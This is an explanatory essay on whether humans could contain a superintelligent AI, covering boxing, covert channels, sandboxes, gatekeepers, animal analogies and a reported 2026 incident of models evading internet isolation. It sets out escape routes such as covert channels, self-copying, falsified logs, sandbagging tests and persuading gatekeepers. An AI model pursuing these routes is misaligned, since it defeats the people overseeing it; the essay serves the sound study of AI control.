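# Can Humans Contain an Agent More Capable Than Themselves?

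## What it means to contain an agent

Containing an agent means keeping it from affecting the world except through channels that its guards allow. People already contain prisoners, zoo animals and suspicious software, but it is much less clear whether they could reliably contain an agent far more capable than themselves, such as a superintelligent AI. Greater intelligence does not by itself guarantee escape. If a dog were guarding several people in a cave with a chain closing the entrance, the people would be far cleverer than the dog, but they could not cut the chain with cleverness alone.

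### The terms

Writers on AI also call containment "confinement" or "boxing", and *Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Containment* (Babcock, Kramar and Yampolskiy, 2017) treats the three words as synonyms. The box is all the barriers around the agent: the locked room, the software that limits what a program can access, and the rules about who may talk to it. In 2002 Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the risks of AI, criticized about the simplest box possible: sealed hardware with one line of communication to the original programmers.

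That line is a channel, meaning any route, intended or not, by which the contained agent can affect the outside. Unintended channels are the harder problem. Lampson (1973), in *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, considered a customer who runs somebody else's program on private data and wants to be sure that it does not pass the data to the program's owner. Blocking files and messages is not enough. The program could encode a few bits in the bill for its services, which the owner also receives. It could also vary how much it computes and how much it reads and writes, and a second program on the same machine could detect the pattern in the machine's performance. Lampson called this last kind of route a covert channel. It may be very slow, but with suitable coding, any nonzero effect on the machine is enough to get the message through.

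A gatekeeper is anyone with the power to let the agent out. This could be a senior researcher or, as Yudkowsky points out, if security were lax enough, a night janitor with a cellphone.

A sandbox is a restricted computing environment in which people run or test software. Web browsers, for example, run a page's code in a sandbox so that the code cannot read the user's files. An air gap is the absence of any network connection between a computer and the outside. Unplugging the network cable creates one if the machine has no wireless link. Both are less secure than they sound. Babcock and colleagues searched a public database of security flaws and found critical holes from the previous two years in every major sandboxing product they looked at. Babcock, Kramár and Yampolskiy (2016) had already noted in *The AGI Containment Problem* that developers may connect an air-gapped machine to get around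 technical problems, and that a program might send radio signals by adjusting details of its computation. An air gap also does not stop an agent from falsifying its test logs. They count trustworthy logs as part of containment, which is sensible because people who rely on falsified logs do not know what they are containing.

A superintelligence is an agent that greatly exceeds the best humans in nearly every field of thought, from physics to negotiation. The idea goes back at least to the 1960s, when the mathematician I. J. Good wrote of an "ultraintelligent machine" that could also design machines better than itself.

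The capability gap is how far the contained agent exceeds its guards at planning, invention, persuasion and similar skills. It varies by skill. If amateurs lock a chess grandmaster in a cellar, the gap is large at chess and perhaps absent at picking locks. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) distinguished a human-level mind running very fast, which he called "weak superhumanity", from a mind of better quality. He doubted that speed alone would produce the better mind, since a dog's mind running at enormous speed might never arrive at a human insight.

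A gap in capability also matters only where the task leaves room for skill. An Alignment Forum entry on superintelligence gives the example of tic-tac-toe, in which even the cleverest possible player cannot beat a human who plays correctly. The entry adds that a superintelligence that badly wanted to win a real game might sabotage its opponent instead. Much of the disagreement about containment is over whether a box can limit an agent to the moves the rules allow, or whether the agent could still act outside them, as a player in a real game can.

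### Containment and alignment

Containment limits what an agent can do, while alignment shapes its goals so that it would do no serious harm even if uncontained. The philosopher Nick Bostrom made this distinction in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, calling the two approaches "capability control" and "motivation selection". *Superintelligence 13*, a reading group's guide to the book, lists several methods of capability control besides boxing (confining the AI). Developers can arrange rewards so that the AI benefits from cooperating, keep it deliberately weak or ignorant, or set tripwires that shut it down when it crosses some boundary.

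If people knew that an agent was aligned, they would not need to contain it. Babcock and colleagues grant this for an AI that had learned human values and would also help its makers find and fix its bugs. They add that, judging by experience with software, developers are very unlikely to get this right on the first try. The case for containment therefore rests on doubt about alignment. People have to run the system to find out what it does, and they want it contained while they do. But as the same three researchers had pointed out in 2016, the tests that would show whether an agent is safe to test may not be safe to run.

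Nor do they expect the box to last. They call containment a tool for testing and development and deny that it is a long-term solution. The reading group's guide raises a further worry, that a boxed AI only buys time until somebody less careful builds one without a box. (It also allows that this may be too gloomy, since a boxed AI might help people reach a more stable position.)

Containment can also hinder the people using the AI. Babcock and colleagues grade containment measures as light, medium or heavy according to how much they do so. A light measure is no more trouble than using a software library. A heavy one might restrict the AI to answering a few multiple-choice questions, which would keep it from talking its way out but also make it far less useful. A common compromise is the oracle, a contained AI that may only answer questions. Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom (2012) write in *Thinking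 inside the box* that even this narrow design "presents considerable challenges".

### Why an agent might leave at all

The usual argument is that an agent would have reason to escape containment even if it did not resent being contained. Whatever it is trying to achieve, more computing power and information would probably help, and there is more of both outside. An agent also cannot achieve anything further once somebody switches it off. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro called the tendencies to acquire resources and avoid shutdown "basic AI drives" and expected them in systems with almost any goal.

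Babcock and colleagues give an example based on the video game *Super Mario Brothers*. Developers train a very capable AI whose only objective is to get a high score. Human players have already found bugs that let them run their own code in the game and set the score to 2,147,483,647, the largest number that fits in the memory reserved for it. The AI would look for these bugs too, since they are as much a part of its world as electricity is of people's. Now suppose the software around the game passes the score along in a format that allows larger numbers. The AI could then raise its score further by finding a flaw in that software and running code on the host computer. It would have escaped two restricted environments without being given any desire for freedom, because each escape raised its score by many orders of magnitude. It would now be running on an ordinary server, where it might discover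 the internet and many other Mario games with low scores.

Several people have found this reasoning unconvincing. The technology writer Kevin Kelly, whom *Superintelligence 13* quotes, sees no clear advantage to an AI in making itself unalterable, and thinks it might as well decide to let anyone alter it. He also thinks that if an AI makes bad decisions, engineers will notice and change the algorithm. The science writer Brian Clegg, reviewing Bostrom's book, thought it gave too little attention to pulling the plug, if necessary by shutting down the power station.

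Clegg's remedy works if the guards notice in time and the agent is still running only where they can cut the power, but an agent that understood its situation could plan around both conditions. Kelly's point is better, since intelligence does not by definition include a wish to leave. Babcock and colleagues write that the subgoals they list as likely would appeal to a wide range of AI systems but "certainly not all". An agent with a small task that it can finish inside the box may gain nothing from leaving. But building agents that reliably have no reason to leave would mean solving a large part of alignment, and the people who want a box are not sure they have solved it, so it makes sense for them to plan for an agent that tries to get out.

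Kelly also remarked that, as far as he could tell, AIs had not yet made a decision that their creators regretted, but that is no longer true. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that several of the company's models got around controls meant to isolate them from the internet during a test in July 2026. The incident shows that a system can escape containment even when nobody set out to build one that would, though it does not establish a general drive to escape.

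### Never certain, unreliable, hopeless

Someone who says a superintelligence would escape may mean that containment is never certain, that it is unreliable, or that it is hopeless. People regularly confuse these claims, even though evidence for one is often poor evidence for another.

Containment is never certain. Lampson thought there was unlikely to be a rigorous way to identify every channel through which information could leak from a system of even moderate complexity, and nobody can deliberately block a channel that nobody has thought of. But containment can be useful without being certain, as bank vaults are. Lampson still argued that a trustworthy system was possible, and suggested that a customer who could tolerate some leakage might settle for a limit on how much information the covert channels can carry.

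Containment is unreliable if it fails more often than the people relying on it can accept, which depends on the box, the agent and what is at stake. The holes found in sandboxing products are evidence of unreliability, at least for products of the mid-2010s used one at a time. Babcock and colleagues went further and saw no reason to think that any of these products would ever contain a smarter-than-human intelligence. They still recommended combining several dissimilar barriers, so that a flaw in one would not open the whole box, and they expected cybersecurity tools to reduce the risk of escape substantially.

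The claim that containment is hopeless means that no box people could build would hold for any useful length of time, however much they spent on it. Vinge came close to this claim when he called confinement "intrinsically impractical". Listing holes in existing boxes cannot establish it, because that requires an argument that covers every possible box, including those nobody has designed yet.

In his talk *What happens when our computers get smarter than we are?* (2015), Bostrom observes that human hackers find bugs in secure software all the time and routinely get past air gaps by deceiving employees. He argues that people therefore should not be confident of containing a superintelligence forever. This seems right, but he then predicts that "sooner or later, it will out", and his premises only support doubt about whether containment will last. Even if the prediction is true, it gives little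 guidance about containment that has to last a month.

In *Can Humans Devise Practical Safeguards That Are Reliable Against an Artificial Superintelligent Agent?*, Vermeer and Heitzenrater describe their work for the research organization RAND. They accept that perfect containment may never exist, but hypothesize that safeguards based on physical and mathematical limits might still deny, delay and expose a hostile superintelligence's actions. Nobody has yet tested this hypothesis against a superintelligence.

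### What "reliably" asks for

Calling a box reliable means little without specifying how long it must hold, how much more capable the agent is than the people containing it, and what chance of failure is acceptable.

The chance of an escape depends on how long a box must hold and how many boxes there are. If a box had the same chance *p* of failing every year, independently of what happened before, the chance of at least one failure in *n* years would be 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. With *p* at 1%, that is about 10% over ten years and 63% over a century, but only about 0.1% over a six-week test. So "it will get out eventually" and "it will almost certainly stay in until the test is over" can both be true of the same box. Similarly, if a thousand boxes each have a 0.1% chance of failing independently, the chance of at least one escape is 63%. In practice the chance would not stay fixed, because guards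 repair holes and a captive may learn from failed attempts.

The size of the capability gap affects how long a test is for the agent. Vinge imagined a captive whose masters think a million times more slowly. An hour on the masters' clock gives that captive about 114 years to think, so even a six-week test would be long for it. The guards may also misjudge the gap, since they are often testing the agent to find out what it can do. For this reason, Babcock and colleagues want a container to stay secure even if the agent is significantly more intelligent than anyone anticipated.

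The tolerable chance of failure depends on how much harm an escape would do. Lampson's customer might accept a leak of a few bits. Babcock and colleagues consider an AI whose escape could do immense damage and leave no second chance, so a failure rate acceptable to that customer would be reckless for such an AI. It also matters whether the guards notice a failure. Vermeer and Heitzenrater put much of their hope in barriers that take an attacker time and energy to overcome, making detection more likely and giving defenders a chance to respond. A usable standard might therefore be a less than one in ten thousand chance that this system, at this measured level of skill, gets an unapproved message out undetected during a thirty-day test. People who argue about whether containment "works" seldom have such a definite standard in mind, and some of them would probably agree if they did.

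### How the subject developed

Lampson posed the confinement problem in 1973 for ordinary programs that might leak data, and did not consider programs more capable than the people confining them. Twenty years later, Vinge discussed confining superhuman machines in reply to the engineer Eric Drexler, who had argued that people could use such machines safely behind rules or physical barriers. In 2002 Yudkowsky played a boxed AI in two text conversations and tried to persuade a human gatekeeper to release him. *Hardening against AI takeover is difficult but we should try*, a commentary on the RAND work, suggests that the outcome of such games may have helped convince early AI safety researchers that constraining a superintelligence was a dead end and that they should work on alignment instead. Bostrom's 2014 book listed boxing as a method of capability control. RAND addressed containment again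 in 2025, both in the paper on safeguards and in *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (2025), which urged AI developers to prepare rapid and flexible containment measures. After the OpenAI incident, containment was no longer mainly a theoretical question, and by September 2026 Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) was reporting that AI labs could no longer guarantee that their agents would stay inside their testing environments.

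## The dog, the cave and the chain

Ten people wake up in a cave with a single entrance. A heavy steel chain blocks it, wound too tightly for anyone to squeeze through, and a dog lies just outside. If anyone tries to leave, the dog barks and bites. It does not know what a lever is, it cannot follow the conversation inside, and any of the ten could outplan it. There are good reasons both to expect the people to get out and to doubt that they will.

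### How the people get out

The captives can easily win over the dog. One of them throws half a sandwich through a gap in the chain, and the dog trots after it. After a few days of this, it likes them and no longer barks when they come to the entrance, so they can study the chain undisturbed. The chain can only hold if its ends stay fastened. If it is bolted into soft limestone, they can scrape the rock away with a harder stone. If it is padlocked, somebody may be able to open the lock with a hairpin. Failing that, they can dig under the chain where the floor is earth, or shout in shifts until a walker hears them.

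The dog would not see most of this as an escape attempt. It understands a person pushing at the chain, because a dog would do that too, but it hears scraping as a dull noise and takes a sandwich as good luck. *AGI Analogies*, an essay on artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most of what people can), makes the same point with a steak and a laser pointer, neither of which an animal recognizes as an attack. According to the essay, the word "defend" makes people think only of attacks that a human-like creature would use.

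The essay then goes too far in telling readers to accept that such an AI could manipulate people as easily as people manipulate cats, and to imagine "literal magic". A steak works on a dog because dogs like meat and people know it. A brilliant stranger who had never met a dog might offer it the wrong food. The steak also only gets the captives past the dog. To get past the chain, they also needed soft rock, a hairpin, an earth floor or a walker within earshot, none of which came from being clever.

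### How the chain holds

Suppose the cave's walls and floor are granite, the captors have emptied everyone's pockets, and the nearest village is fifty kilometers away. A ten-millimeter lifting chain of a common grade breaks under a load of about twelve tonnes. If each captive could pull with a force of 100 kilograms, which is generous, breaking it would take about 120 of them, and they would all have to grip the same chain. Unlike the dog, the captives can work this out, but knowing it doesn't help them break the chain.

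Cleverness lets people do things that their muscles alone cannot, but they usually need objects to do them. Bolt cutters multiply the force of a hand many times over, but knowing how they work does not help a prisoner who has none.

The web developer Maciej Cegłowski makes a similar point in *Superintelligence* (2016), a talk about AI on his website, Idle Words. He argues that people who worry about AI treat intelligence as a property of single minds, when most of what it achieves depends on a whole civilization. The castaways in the television comedy *Gilligan's Island* include one of the great minds of their time, who makes a radio out of coconuts, but they cannot build a boat. If somebody stranded Intel's best chip designers on a desert island, Cegłowski adds, they would need centuries to start making microchips again.

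The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that works on AI risk, answered him in *Response to Cegłowski on superintelligence* (2017). The response suggests thinking of an AI in a server farm as many Einsteins, with enough on a single rack of computers to fill several villages. They would immediately share every new insight and could start from everything that humanity already knows. This answers half of the objection, because a contained AI could bring a civilization's knowledge and a large workforce into the cave with it. But Intel's designers already have the knowledge when they land on the island. They are stuck because they have no factory, and more designers would not give them one.

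### What decides the outcome

In both caves, a dog guards human captives, so the capability gap is the same and something else must determine whether the captives get out. The table starts with the granite cave and changes one condition at a time.

| Change to the granite cave | Likely outcome | How much cleverness helps |
|---|---|---|
| None | The chain holds | Hardly at all |
| A hacksaw in somebody's rucksack | They get out the same day | A little |
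| A year's food and water | Uncertain | A fair amount |
| A hundred captives instead of ten | The chain holds | A little |
| A friend outside with bolt cutters | They get out | Mainly in getting word to the friend |
| A keeper who opens the chain every day | They probably get out | A great deal |
| A second passage that the dog has never found | They probably get out | A great deal |

Tools make the most obvious difference, but a guard may not recognize them. A dog that searched the rucksack would take the sandwich and leave the hacksaw. For a contained AI, a tool is anything it can run or control, such as a programming language, a laboratory robot or a fault in the computer it runs on.

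Time helps a clever captive, who can learn from failed attempts. Over a year the ten could learn when the dog sleeps and test every link of the chain and every crack in the rock. That would help them escape only if there were a weakness to find. Time also helps the guard if somebody inspects the chain each week, but the dog cannot do that.

Having more captives helps less than one might expect. A hundred people could pull with at most ten tonnes of force, which is still not enough, and they could not all grip the chain at once. They could search faster, and one of them might be a locksmith, but they would also need ten times as much food.

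A helper outside can make the captives' own abilities almost irrelevant. A friend with bolt cutters only needs to know where the cave is. Cleverness matters more if the captives have no such friend and need to get help from a passing stranger, for instance by persuading him that they are victims of a crime and not dangerous criminals.

The keeper's daily visit is a different kind of weakness because it makes containment depend on the guard's judgment. While the chain stays shut, nobody has to make any decisions. Once somebody opens it to bring in food and take out letters, the guard has to tell permitted from forbidden traffic, and a guard much less capable than the prisoners will be bad at that. For example, a dog could sniff every letter without noticing that one contained a map.

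The gap matters for the hidden passage too. The dog watches the entrance it knows about, while the captives feel a draft at the back of the cave and start moving rocks. Whoever searches better knows more exits, and the chain blocks only the exits it crosses. So a large gap helps the captives a great deal wherever there is something to find or somebody to fool, but very little against the chain itself.

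### Who made the chain

A person forged the chain and chose the cave, and a dog could have done neither. This is the main difference between the picture and containing an AI, and it weakens the case for the chain more than it may seem to. The people in the granite cave are confined mostly by the work of other people as clever as they are, and the dog is little more than an alarm. The example is therefore poor evidence that a guard can contain a much more capable prisoner by its own efforts.

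Humans containing a superintelligence would be better off than the dog. They know what steel is, and they can choose the cave, search it for passages before anyone moves in, and test the chain with far more force than the captives could apply. But they would have to do this without help from anyone as capable as the superintelligence, unless they already had another AI they could trust.

That disadvantage matters more for some parts of the box than for others. A chain is no weaker because its maker was less clever than the prisoner, and the same is true of any barrier that relies on physics. But the prisoner may be much better than the designers were at finding a passage they overlooked. Designing the box therefore gives humans a large advantage on the escape routes they have thought of, but not much on the others.

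In *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?*, the computer scientist Vincent Conitzer points out a similar flaw in his own animal analogy. He imagines ants that have got humans to serve them, but admits that the analogy is "very much broken", since humans and ants both evolved while AI is "of our own creation". This difference makes containment easier, because the makers of an AI can choose what to train it on, pause it, delete its memory of earlier events and run it a thousand times in slightly different environments to see what it tries. No jailer can do that with human prisoners. However, an AI that realized it was being tested could behave well until the test was over.

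Other differences favor the prisoner. A person who escapes is gone from the cell, so a head count would reveal the escape. Software can escape by copying itself, leaving the original in the box so that nothing seems to be missing. The copy would not need a body to act in the world. As MIRI points out, a program with an internet connection can trade stocks, hire freelancers, telephone people and rent more computers. Catching the copy would not be enough if it had already made others.

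The copy has to fit through some channel. An AI whose files filled one terabyte would need about 250 years to copy itself out at 1,000 bits per second. But it might not have to send all of itself, because a short message could be enough if it got somebody outside to act for the AI.

Unlike the stranger with the turnip, the AI would probably also know its guards well. Its predecessors, today's language models, learn from far more human writing than any person could read.

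Perhaps the most important difference is that the dog wants nothing from the people in the cave, so it loses nothing if the chain stays shut forever. People build AI to get work out of it, so they have to open the chain. In his *Superintelligence FAQ* (2016), the blogger Scott Alexander imagines a superintelligence in an airtight chamber deep underground, with no internet connection and only trained security experts to talk to. He calls this AI "possibly safe but definitely useless". But if the experts ask it for a cancer cure and use the answer, people will mass-produce a chemical of the AI's choosing and inject it into millions of patients.

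"Definitely useless" is too strong, because some answers are much easier to check than to find. For example, a simple program can verify a formal mathematical proof line by line. A guard can accept such a proof without trusting the prisoner, although checking it does not rule out a message hidden in how it is written. A drug is harder to check, because a trial can show whether patients recover but may miss an effect that takes ten years to appear.

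Conitzer's ants lose most of the benefit of having servants cleverer than themselves when the humans who serve them are strictly restricted. In one version the humans may only answer the ants' questions, much like an oracle. They can tell the ants where food and predators are, but they cannot explain infectious disease, so a fungus kills the colonies. In another version the humans may act, but only in ways that an ant would recognize. They steer infected ants away from the nest but may not use an antifungal, and many colonies collapse. Conitzer assumes that the restrictions hold and asks whether the ants would be satisfied with the result. Humans guarding a more capable agent would have a reason to loosen its restrictions a little each time it had something valuable to offer.

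### Lions, frogs and gorillas

Most animal analogies in this debate leave out the cave. Alexander compares people facing a superintelligence with lions facing people. Lions are bigger, stronger and faster than humans, whose only advantage is intelligence, yet humans keep lions in zoos, hunt them for sport and have brought them close to extinction. Unlike the dog analogy, this comparison shows that a large enough gap in intelligence can outweigh a great physical disadvantage.

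But the lions never had humanity in a cage. Alexander raises this objection himself, noting that a lone human among lions, with nothing to build technology from, "is going to get ripped to shreds". He replies that a superintelligence would have all of human civilization around it to manipulate. His example is Satoshi Nakamoto, the unidentified inventor of Bitcoin, who turned a post on a cryptography forum into a fortune of billions. This reply works for an AI that is already online but not for a contained one, because the box is meant to cut the agent off from human civilization.

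The lion picture also rests on one unusual species, humans. The forum post *Humans, chimpanzees and other animals* looks for other cases in which a cleverer animal lives alongside a less clever one. Chimpanzees share territory with leopards and lions, which quite often kill them, and they do not seem to reshape their surroundings as humans do. The post's author, who claims no expertise, knows of no general pattern in which the cleverest animal in an area controls the rest. Something about humans seems to make the difference, and it is an open question whether a more capable agent could gain a similar advantage over them.

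Several readers who replied to the post attribute human dominance to accumulated culture. One cites the anthropologist Joseph Henrich, who collected cases of European explorers dying in places where local people lived well. The same reader has a physics degree but doesn't know how to make bronze. Another quotes the writer David Chapman, who argues that humans were no more powerful than chimpanzees for hundreds of thousands of years, until technology began to accumulate. Chapman may overstate this, since hunter-gatherers had fire and good weapons. If these readers are right, humans dominate lions because they have a civilization that makes rifles. An AI trained on that civilization's writing would inherit its knowledge, but whether it could also use its weapons and other technology would depend on how it was contained.

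People sometimes compare humans to pet frogs to illustrate an even wider gap in ability. However many frogs band together, they have almost no chance of stopping their owner from doing something they dislike. The owner has more resources, uses tactics they could never understand and can pick any of them up with one hand. This is a fair warning against relying on many guards who all have the same blind spots. But the analogy assumes that the owner is free and at home. If the owner were locked in a safe guarded by the frogs, greater intelligence would help much less.

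The frog comparison is also an argument about how large the gap could become. Humans are far more intelligent than frogs, but the difference in energy use is comparatively small, so there is no obvious reason for intelligence to have a ceiling just above the human level. This seems plausible, though it has little bearing on AI systems only slightly more capable than people. Someone who expects all containment to fail when the gap is vast could still think it worth having while the gap is small.

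The best known of these comparisons is probably with gorillas. The computer scientist Stuart Russell remarks in Scientific American's *Should We Fear Supersmart Robots?* (2016) that if gorillas had accidentally created humans, they would probably wish they had not. He developed the idea in his 2019 book *Human Compatible*. As a Cato Institute review quotes it, the "gorilla problem" is whether humans can keep "their supremacy and autonomy" in a world with much more intelligent machines. In this comparison the weaker side also creates the stronger one, and its own future then depends on what the stronger side permits.

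The gorilla analogy is a weak argument about containment. The ancestors of gorillas did not design humans, did not know that a rival lineage was splitting off about ten million years ago, and never tried to contain it. The fate of gorillas shows what can happen to a species that takes no precautions.

Russell bases his argument against containment on firewalls, not apes. He is replying to researchers who want to seal machines behind a firewall and use them only to answer questions. He thinks the plan is unlikely to work, and adds that it would mean giving up on superintelligent robots. His reason is that nobody has yet invented a firewall that is secure against ordinary humans, "let alone superintelligent machines". This is better evidence than the ape comparison because it concerns real barriers and real attackers, but it applies most directly to boxes of the same kind. A firewall exists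 to let some traffic through, like the keeper who opens the chain every day, so its failures are weak evidence about a machine with no connection at all.

### The cat and the emus

Cegłowski's talk answers animal analogies with examples in which the animal wins. In one, the physicist Stephen Hawking, who was severely disabled, wants to get his cat into a carrier. Cegłowski says Hawking could spend his whole career studying what motivates cats and still not talk the cat into it. He defends the choice of Hawking by saying that an AI would start on a server, without a body, and would also have to talk to get what it wanted from people. Albert Einstein could try to physically force his cat in, but that contest would have nothing to do with intelligence, and the cat might do well.

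MIRI answers that Hawking could hire somebody to put the cat in the carrier, and that an AI with an internet connection could also hire people. It adds that Einstein would not need force if he had time to train the cat with rewards. Both answers are correct, but both depend on a condition from the cave. Hawking needs money and a helper outside, and Einstein needs time and treats. If Hawking could not contact anyone, he could not get the cat into the carrier.

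MIRI's other answer, which is harder to dismiss, is that it is easier to persuade, hire or blackmail a person than a cat through text alone, because humans are more social and act on abstract ideas and chains of reasoning. No argument can persuade a cat to get into its carrier, because the cat cannot understand arguments. A human gatekeeper who is clever enough to judge the prisoner's answers can also be persuaded by them.

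Another reader of *Humans, chimpanzees and other animals* uses the game of chicken to argue that being unable to bargain can even be a strength. Two drivers race toward each other, and whoever swerves loses, but if neither swerves they both die. A driver who visibly commits to going straight beats a rational opponent, whose best response is to swerve. "Stupid can beat smart", the reader concludes, because committing takes less thought than responding. For containment, this suggests a gatekeeper who does not have the key, or a lock on a timer that nobody can override. A prisoner would gain nothing by persuading or threatening such a guard, though it could still look for another exit.

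Cegłowski uses the emus to argue that even groups of humans can fail to control less intelligent animals. In the 1930s, Australia sent soldiers with machine guns to reduce the emu population and help struggling farmers. By his account, the emus won by avoiding open battle, scattering and disappearing into the landscape.

The joke does refute the idea that the cleverer side always wins, but the emus' situation was almost the reverse of containment. They were the less clever side, loose in open country, and had only to keep away from the soldiers. Guards have an easier task than the soldiers did, because watching one place is easier than shooting thousands of birds. But a single escape might be disastrous, whereas the soldiers could miss most of the emus without disaster.

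MIRI also objects that one campaign is too short a test, because repeated encounters favor the more intelligent and adaptive side. People once fought rats with clubs and cats, and now they use traps, poison and birth control. Researchers have developed a genetic modification that could wipe out a species of mosquito. A modified male fathers only sons, who carry the same gene and also father only sons, until too few females are left for the species to survive.

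This account fits pest control, but it depends on the more capable side being able to fail and try again with a better plan. Humans could fail against rats for centuries because the rats could not punish them for trying. A contained AI gets another attempt only if its guards miss the last one or decide to keep running it anyway. Guards who notice failed attempts can therefore remove much of the advantage that MIRI describes, though they restore some of it if they fix the vulnerability and restart the same system.

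### What an analogy can settle

A single imagined case can refute a claim about all cases. The granite cave challenges the claim that the cleverer side always gets out, since it is hard to see how anyone could leave it with bare hands. The second passage shows that even an unbreakable barrier is not enough if there is a way around it. Imagined cases can also expose assumptions. Hawking's failure with the cat makes intelligence seem weak only because the example assumes he is alone and cannot hire help.

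These analogies are no basis for estimating the probability that a superintelligence would escape. The captives probably get out in four of the seven rows of the table above, but that 57% depends on which cases the table includes. Adding three more rows, in which captives escape using a hacksaw, a rope and a crowbar, would raise the figure to 70% without adding any evidence about AI.

The choice of animal is just as arbitrary. Huxiu's *AI驯化人，是不是人驯化狗的下一集？* (2026), a Chinese essay whose title asks whether AI taming humans is the sequel to humans taming dogs, starts from a popular post about how well dogs have done by living with a far cleverer species. According to the post, there are about a billion dogs, most are fairly happy, and hardly any have to work. The essay then turns to working horses, whose number in the United States fell from 26 million in 1915 to 3 million in 1960, after machines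 had taken over their jobs. Dogs and horses both lived under humans, so the size of the gap in intelligence cannot explain why one did so much better than the other.

Conitzer assumes that somebody has already got a superintelligence to obey, and asks what life would then be like for his ants. He does not use them to estimate whether anyone could do it. To estimate how likely a box is to fail, we would need either a record of real boxes that were not selected by outcome, or a general argument that applies to every box, including the granite one.

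## The argument that a large capability gap defeats any guard

The usual general argument that containing a far more capable agent is hopeless goes roughly like this:

1. An agent far more capable than its guards can search more possible actions than the guards can list.
2. Some of those actions lead out of the box.
3. The guards can block only the actions they foresee.
4. One successful escape is enough.
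5. So if the capability gap is large enough, the agent will get out of any box.

Few people spell out this argument in steps. But the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in *Controlling the options AIs can pursue* (2025), describes similar reasoning as the main source of skepticism about boxing among people who work on AI alignment. On this view, a superintelligence has strategies too varied and sophisticated for people to block.

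The conclusion does not follow even if all four premises are true. Let E be the set of actions that would get the agent out of a particular box if nobody blocked them. Let A be the set of actions that the agent can find and carry out, and B the set that the guards have blocked. The agent can escape only if some action is in both E and A but not in B. A might contain a billion actions and B only a hundred, but those hundred could include everything in E. A wider capability gap enlarges A but does not change E, which depends on the walls, the wiring and the people on duty. The conclusion would follow only if every box had at least one way out that its guards had not blocked and that a capable enough agent would find, which is a much stronger claim than that some actions lead out.

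### Thinking faster

An agent could search through more possible actions than its guards can just by thinking faster. Vinge asks his readers to imagine being locked in their own houses, with limited data access to masters outside who think a million times more slowly. At that ratio, five years for the prisoner would be less than three minutes for the masters. Vinge has little doubt that over a period of years the prisoner could come up with "helpful advice" that would incidentally set him free.

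Speed gives the prisoner more time to think but no more contact with the masters. If a master takes a minute to read and answer each message, the prisoner waits almost two years of its own time for every reply and gets at most sixty replies an hour, the same as a prisoner who thinks at ordinary speed. If the prisoner is software, the masters may also be able to control when it runs. If they ran it for one second per question and then paused it, it would have about twelve days to think about each answer, instead of years.

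MIRI imagines a superintelligence as, at the very least, a small nation of brilliant scientists working ten thousand times faster than people, so that a week gives them about 190 years. It accepts that experiments would slow them down, just as traffic and time in the store keep a car that goes a hundred times faster from making a shopping trip a hundred times shorter. But MIRI argues that a fast thinker would treat every experiment as engineers treat a space probe, planning and simulating so much beforehand that it needs few real tests. This is a good argument where the agent already knows enough to simulate accurately what it would otherwise test. The agent may know a great deal about human psychology and common operating systems, but it cannot accurately simulate a lock whose design it has never seen.

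Vinge's prisoner also escapes only if his masters take his advice. The example is good evidence that faster thinking makes a communication channel more dangerous, but it has little bearing on confinement that lets no advice out.

### Captives with a universe to think in

Yudkowsky's short story *That Alien Message* (2008) puts humanity in the prisoner's place. Its people have an average IQ of 140, and one in every thousand is a potential Einstein. One night the stars begin to change in brightness, and the changes turn out to encode pictures sent by aliens outside the universe. The pictures arrive years apart, though only a moment passes for the aliens. People gradually work out the physics of the aliens' world, realize that they are living in a simulation and conclude that their keepers are not very bright. They hide what they have understood and get the aliens to connect them to the aliens'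 internet. Then they trick someone outside into making proteins that assemble into tiny machines under human control.

The main objection to the story is that its captives have far more to work with than a real AI would. They have a universe full of matter to build computers from and experiment on, while an AI has only the hardware its guards give it. The rest of humanity would probably have more computing power than the AI until it had taken over a good deal. Real guards would also have watched many weaker AIs first, and some of those would probably have made clumsy attempts to escape.

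The objection is stronger when applied to computing power than to data. Yudkowsky's captives infer alien psychology from very little data, which is hard to believe because many different species could have sent the same pictures. A real AI would have less to infer because it would have learned from human writing, including computer security manuals. It would mainly lack information about its own box and a way to run physical experiments.

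The story is most convincing when the alien keepers badly underestimate the captives because their answers are slow and halting. A real AI could encourage the same mistake by deliberately doing poorly on tests of its abilities, which researchers call sandbagging. But the keepers also give the captives an internet connection, and the keepers' world has laboratories that fill orders from strangers. Without these, the captives could not have escaped, however well they understood their prison.

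### Methods the guards would not recognize

A more capable agent may use strategies its guards would never think of, not just faster versions of familiar ones. In *AGI Analogies*, two cats agree to stay in one place no matter what happens. A person then shines a laser pointer on the carpet, and the cats chase the dot. No cat would think of developing laser technology to make another cat break a promise, so the cats could not have prepared for it. The essay suggests that an AI might find something equivalent for people, perhaps a long sequence of vowels that makes whoever reads it let the AI out.

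The dot, like the steak that wins over a dog, works only because people know the animal and have the object. Nobody knows whether there is a human equivalent of the dot, let alone one that works through text. The essay's other example is the cow, which people house, feed and protect because it is delicious, though they also keep it behind fences. A human looking for a rich protector would never have thought of being delicious, but the cow didn't think of it either, so the example isn't evidence of how many options a clever agent can search.

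Conitzer's ant analogy illustrates the point better. He needs an analogy because, as he notes, people cannot give direct examples of options that no human could have dreamed of. In one of his imagined memoirs, humans who serve ants get satisfaction from killing anteaters. They eventually cover much of the land with anteater farms and drop the anteaters right next to ant colonies so that they can spear the animals there. The ants could not have foreseen this, and no one could explain it to them afterward, because they cannot understand what an anteater farm is.

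An AI might not be as far beyond people as people are beyond ants. Conitzer finds it implausible that human intelligence is close to the limit, because humans appeared so recently. He takes more seriously the idea that people, with language, culture and some help from AI, could learn to understand everything that matters. But he sees no grounds for confidence in this, and points out that people still have little intuitive grasp of quantum physics a century after its development. People do have one advantage over ants, because they know there are things they do not understand and can make a rule of refusing whatever they cannot follow.

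Such rules let guards block things they did not foresee, so we should reject the premise that they can't. A guard who passes on only slips of paper reading "yes" or "no" blocks every other written message without having to think of it first. But the rule covers only the writing. If the prisoner chooses when to hand over the slips, their timing could carry a second message, much like the covert channels Lampson warned about, so somebody still has to foresee the kinds of channel a rule should cover.

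Guards can also stop a plan they did not foresee if they recognize it while it is under way. Carlsmith therefore distinguishes strategies that people could not have come up with from strategies that people could not recognize as harmful until too late. He thinks a superintelligence would have some strategies that fit both descriptions. But recognizing a harmful plan is usually easier than finding and blocking every one in advance.

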